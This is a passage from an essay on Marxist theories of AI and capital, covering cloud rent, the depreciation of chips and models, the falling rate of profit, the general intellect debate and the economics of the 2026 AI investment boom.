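They add that a commercial failure of generative AI could put some of the seven companies out of business. The data centres could still survive if Marx was right about bankrupt railway builders.

In *Cole Sansom reviews Cybernetic Circulation Complex* (2026), Sansom thinks the book goes a long way towards explaining the industry's wealth, but objects that it sometimes blurs the difference between companies that sell many products of their own, such as Apple, and companies that clearly fit the circulation model, such as Meta. Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni anticipated this objection, answering that a smartphone is a shopping device and that a data centre manages transactions. By that reasoning, companies that make delivery vans or cash registers would be circulation companies too. Nvidia is a harder case than Apple because it earned nearly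 90% of its revenue in the year to January 2025 from data-centre products, which other companies buy as equipment. This is a serious gap in a theory of who controls AI, because control of computing begins with chips.

### Has "cloud capital" replaced capitalism?

Sansom also credits the book with refuting the economist Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, who argues that the technology giants have replaced capitalism with "technofeudalism". In ZNetwork's *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis*, Varoufakis restates the theory for Marxist readers. He distinguishes ordinary capital, the produced means of making commodities, from "cloud capital", networked machines that make no commodities and instead change people's behaviour. Amazon's Alexa, for example, learns what its owner likes, wins her trust and then recommends a bicycle. Amazon played no part in making the bicycle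 but keeps up to 40% of the price. Varoufakis calls this share cloud rent. He denies that Amazon's website is a market, because buyers and sellers meet only when its algorithm matches them, and compares it to the Soviet planning agency Gosplan.

Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni see the same companies as capitalist firms that profit by speeding up the sale of what others produce. Pal and Harris raise another objection, mainly to a related theory by McKenzie Wark. They argue in *Capital is Dead. Long Live Capital!* that analysts can identify a new mode of production only once the change is complete, so it is premature to announce one while firms still compete and accumulate capital as before. Varoufakis himself says the technology giants are as ruthlessly driven as Edison and Ford were, which makes the break with capitalism look smaller than his subtitle, *What Killed Capitalism*, suggests.

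He is closer to his critics on AI as infrastructure than their quarrel suggests. He writes that when Amazon rents out server space or OpenAI sells subscriptions, they are supplying commodities in the ordinary way. A baker who rents a model to plan her deliveries pays for a service, as she does for gas. She pays cloud rent when a platform finds her a customer and takes a cut of the sale. If her customers let AI assistants choose their bread, the company that rented her the model could also decide whether anyone bought from her, and the service fee and the cloud rent would merge.

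## Data centres and trained models: AI as fixed capital

A baker who rents an AI model to plan her deliveries owns no part of it. Under Marx's definitions, her fee is circulating capital, like a road toll, and the computers that run the model are fixed capital for the cloud company that owns them.

Khreiche summarizes the first chapter of *Inhuman Power* as claiming that AI is becoming "a fixed component of capital", as railways did in the nineteenth century. AI's fixed capital consists of buildings, chips and trained models, which lose value at very different rates.

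### Buildings, chips and trained models

A data-centre building easily fits Marx's category of fixed capital. Amazon spreads the cost of its buildings over up to 40 years, and one building can house several generations of computers. Chips are fixed capital too, but Amazon spreads the cost of its servers over only five or six years. The electricity the servers use is circulating capital, like the gas for the baker's oven.

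Timcke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, argues that trained models are also fixed capital, since a company trains a model once and then uses it repeatedly. This follows Marx's definition. But Timcke goes too far when he adds that serving another user takes hardly any extra labour or energy. Copying a model takes hardly any, but every answer uses chip time and electricity, and he later counts the cost of running models among the reasons for the industry's losses.

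A trained model is an unusual machine because it is cheap to copy. In Marx's theory, a machine's value depends on what it would cost to reproduce today, not on what its owner paid. A company that keeps its weights secret forces rivals to pay for their own training, so its model stays valuable as long as training is expensive. An open-weight model can be reproduced for the cost of a download. Marx remarked that the laws of electromagnetism cost nothing once discovered, but that using them for telegraphy requires expensive apparatus. An open-weight model is like one of those laws, with the data centre as the apparatus needed to use it.

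Company accounts are a poor guide to the value of models. AI laboratories generally record training as a research expense in the year it occurs, so even a very expensive model may not appear among their assets. Published figures for capital spending mostly cover buildings and equipment.

### How more equipment can lower the profit rate

Suppose a company spends 1,000 on AI equipment that lasts five years and so passes 200 of value a year on to its output. It also spends 100 a year on electricity and materials and 100 on wages, and its workers add 100 of surplus value. The year's output is worth 500. The company advanced 1,200 at the start, so its profit rate is 100/1,200, or 8.3%.

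The table compares this company with two others that have the same workers, wages and running costs but paid different amounts for their equipment.

| Cost of equipment | Passed on per year | Yearly output | Capital advanced | Profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 500 | 1,200 | 8.3% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 700 | 2,200 | 4.5% |
| 500 | 100 | 400 | 700 | 14.3% |

The company with equipment worth 2,000 produces more valuable output, but the whole increase comes from the equipment. Surplus value is still 100, so the profit rate drops to 4.5%. Marx thought competition pushes every firm in this direction, because each buys machines to get ahead of the others, so the general rate of profit tends to fall.

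The example keeps surplus value fixed, which is a large assumption. A company that doubles its equipment usually expects to sell more or to employ fewer people. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved that, if real wages stay the same, techniques that cut firms' costs cannot lower the general rate of profit. Marxists have argued about his assumptions ever since. The arithmetic therefore shows what could go wrong if the extra equipment brings in no extra surplus value.

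According to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. At the end of October, Amazon planned to spend $220 billion for the year, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Some of this has little to do with AI, since Amazon's total includes warehouses. But Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capital spending over their whole history at just over $2 trillion, so in 2026 alone they will spend about half as much as in all earlier years together.

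### Machines that lose value before they wear out

After two years, the company that paid 1,000 has recovered 400 and has 600 still to recover. If a new set of the same equipment now costs only 500, the old set, with three of its five years left, is worth 300. The company loses the other 300, which is as much as its workers add in surplus value in three years. Competition imposes this loss, because a newcomer with the cheaper equipment can sell the same output for 400 a year. The older company has to match that price, so it recovers only 100 a year on its equipment.

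Marx used the term *moral depreciation* for the value a machine loses, even when almost new, because someone can make the same machine more cheaply or has made a better one. Charles Babbage, whose book on manufacturing Marx used, reported in 1832 that a net-making machine in good repair had sold for £60 a few years after it cost £1,200. Marx concluded that owners would want to run their machines day and night, to recover the cost before something better appeared. Cloud companies have the same reason to keep their chips running. Their customers have a reason to rent, because the owner bears the loss, so firms are more likely to draw AI from a common service.

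The price of AI has fallen faster than any price Babbage saw. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. Estimates of the rate vary widely with the test and the method, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites figures ranging from 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

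Much of the fall in the cost of AI comes from better models and software that run on the same chips, so the chips themselves don't lose value at that rate. If they did, equipment worth 1,000 would be worth about 77 a year later, and nobody would build a data centre. Roodman and Bye say that the cost of AI has fallen six times faster than the cost of computing. If this compares compound rates, computing gets about a third cheaper each year and halves in price in less than two years, much as in the example. Trained models lose value much faster. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, and suggest that a company can charge a premium only briefly before competitors catch up.

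Accountants have to guess how long the chips will last. A longer estimated life means a smaller depreciation charge each year and a higher reported profit. Microsoft raised its estimate for servers from four years to six in 2022, Alphabet did the same in 2023, and Meta went from five years to five and a half in 2025. Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five in 2025 because of the pace of AI development, and the change added $1.4 billion to its costs that year. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, describes the dispute over these estimates. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest firms will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, whereas Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, does not find the companies'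 estimates unreasonable.

Better software lets an old chip do more, as Nadella says, but it also improves what new chips can do. At the rate implied by Roodman and Bye's comparison, a company could replace a five-year-old chip's computing power for about an eighth of the chip's original price. Companies can still earn money from old chips for now because demand for AI chips exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Much of the moral depreciation may therefore happen all at once when the shortage ends.

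### Whose general intellect?

AI companies build these machines out of what people know, so the Marxist dispute over the general intellect matters here. Paolo Virno, a leading post-operaismo writer, argued that Marx had identified the general intellect too completely with machinery and overlooked the knowledge that people hold and share when they talk and work together. An employer cannot own that knowledge as it owns a machine. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors read Marx as placing the general intellect in capital's machines, and they see AI as capital's attempt to become independent of labour. Diab (2020) agrees with them in *The General Artificial Intellect*, a thesis on automated factories, Uber and smart cities that Dyer-Witheford co-supervised.

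Language models offer some support for both sides. Companies train them on the writing of an enormous number of people, as a post-operaismo writer would expect, but can then run them without consulting any of those people. The two sides disagree about control, and Steinhoff looked for evidence in the AI industry, where post-operaismo should come closest to being right. If skilled workers are escaping capital's control anywhere, the people who build AI should be among them.

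For his thesis he studied industry documents and interviewed workers and managers. He traced how a machine-learning system is made, from preparing the data to building and deploying the model. He concluded that capital still controlled this work and that companies were already automating parts of it with tools like Google's AutoML, which does some of the model building. Post-operaismo, he wrote, "mistakes obsolescence for autonomy". *Inhuman Power* similarly warns, in a passage Khreiche quotes, that everyone from the data scientists to the people who clean the data may be building their own replacement.

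Steinhoff chose his test case well, but interviews can't show how common such control is, or whether workers' position has improved or worsened over the years. He also co-wrote the book, and Dyer-Witheford supervised the thesis, so the thesis is not independent support for the book.

Michael Heinrich, a German scholar of Marx, objects to relying on the "Fragment on Machines", the part of the *Grundrisse* where Marx predicted that production based on exchange value would break down once wealth depended more on science than on hours of labour. Heinrich argued in 2013 that Marx wrote this before he had worked out his own theory, and that he dropped the reasoning in *Capital*. Marx argues there that machinery makes the things workers buy cheaper, so they cover their wages in fewer hours and spend more of the day producing profit for their employer. If cheaper goods allowed the baker's wage to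 fall from £120 to £90, her employer's surplus value would rise from £120 to £150 without any change in her hours. Marx called this gain relative surplus value. In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2026) models his theory of automation on this part of *Capital*.

Heinrich's objection counts most against left accelerationists who expect automation to bring capitalism down. It counts less against Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors, because Marx is, if anything, harsher in *Capital* than in the notebooks about machines as weapons against workers. But the objection does make their phrase "independence from labour" awkward. In *Capital*, machines help employers get more surplus value out of workers, and a capitalism with no workers would have no surplus value unless machines could create it.

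### Could a machine create value?

The authors take this possibility seriously in their third chapter. Marx defined labour power as the mental and physical capacities that a human being uses to produce useful things, and an artificial general intelligence might have equivalent capacities. Khreiche reports that the authors draw on animal studies and advanced machine learning to question Marx's assumption that humans are unique. One of their examples is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and made creativity look less exclusively human. If a machine could learn and do any job that a person can, it might also add new value, and classing it as fixed capital would then be a mistake.

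Marx defines a wage worker as someone who owns her capacity to work and has to sell it to live. Like an ox, a machine owned by a company would not be a worker in this sense, however capable it was, because it would neither own its capacity to work nor need wages.

Orthodox Marxists reply that value is a social relation between people. It expresses how a society divides human working time, so a machine can only pass on the value it already has. Suppose the company with equipment worth 1,000 dismisses its staff and pays 100 a year for an artificial general intelligence instead. On the orthodox view, the company's output is worth 400, with no surplus value. If the machine adds as much value as the workers did, the output is still worth 500.

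The company's accounts would not be enough to tell who was right. Marx held that competition distributes surplus value among firms roughly in proportion to their capital, so even a company without workers could profit from surplus value created elsewhere. The two views would predict different profits only if most of the economy ran without people. The orthodox reply is consistent, but it is true largely by definition and offers little help in imagining such an economy.

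Lohmann (2026), in *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology*, thinks the question rests on a fantasy. He calls it false propaganda to say that companies might reach artificial general intelligence by "scaling" (training ever larger models). Current models are still not general replacements for staff. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported testing six of them, including two of the best, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. But this result covers only today's models, so it does not settle Lohmann's claim about what scaling could ever achieve.

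### A response to crisis?

Timcke's main argument is that the AI investment boom is a response to a crisis in which capitalists have more money than they can invest profitably elsewhere, and that it has not founded a new productive order. Training GPT-3 cost about $5 million in 2020 and training GPT-4 about $100 million in 2023, and forecasts for the next generation ran from $500 million to $1 billion. Timcke argues that wages are small compared with spending on training and data centres, which would make AI firms resemble the company with equipment worth 2,000. But he also reports that a competitive research team costs nearly $1 billion a year, about as much as the highest forecast for a training run, so his claim about wages depends mostly on the cost of data centres. He also says that the figures are consistent with his hypothesis but do not prove it.

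Timcke expects the laboratories to have trouble recovering what they spend. Competition pushes prices down towards the cost of running the models, and free models limit what anyone can charge. Investors could then own more computing capacity than they can use at a profit.

The revenue figures in his own introduction weaken this part of the argument. He reports there that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue had reached $47 billion by mid-2026 after a surge in business customers. But when he argues that the laboratories lose money, he uses 2025 figures of $5 billion for Anthropic and $12 billion for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue at the mid-2026 rate would cover that and leave about $7 billion a year for salaries and other expenses. This may not be a profit, but it is far from the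 hopeless business Timcke describes.

His point about speculation is better supported. Investors' expectations of Anthropic grew even faster than its sales. In 2025 they valued the company at about 12 times its yearly revenue, and by mid-2026 at about $965 billion, more than 20 times a much larger revenue.

The owners of data centres are also in a mixed position. Amazon has plenty of customers, and reported that its cloud business grew 36.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, its fastest growth in 18 quarters. But the company as a whole is investing more than its business generates. Over the same twelve months, its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, went from a surplus of $18.2 billion to a deficit of $7.6 billion, mainly because of AI.

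These figures can't show whether AI has founded a new productive order, because that depends on how customers use it. Timcke cites a 2025 survey to argue that business use is still experimental, but Anthropic's growth since then suggests that many firms have gone beyond experiments. He also allows that, after heavy losses, AI could become utility-like infrastructure with regulated returns. Such infrastructure would be very close to what Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors mean by the means of cognition, even if the boom that paid for it began as a response to crisis.
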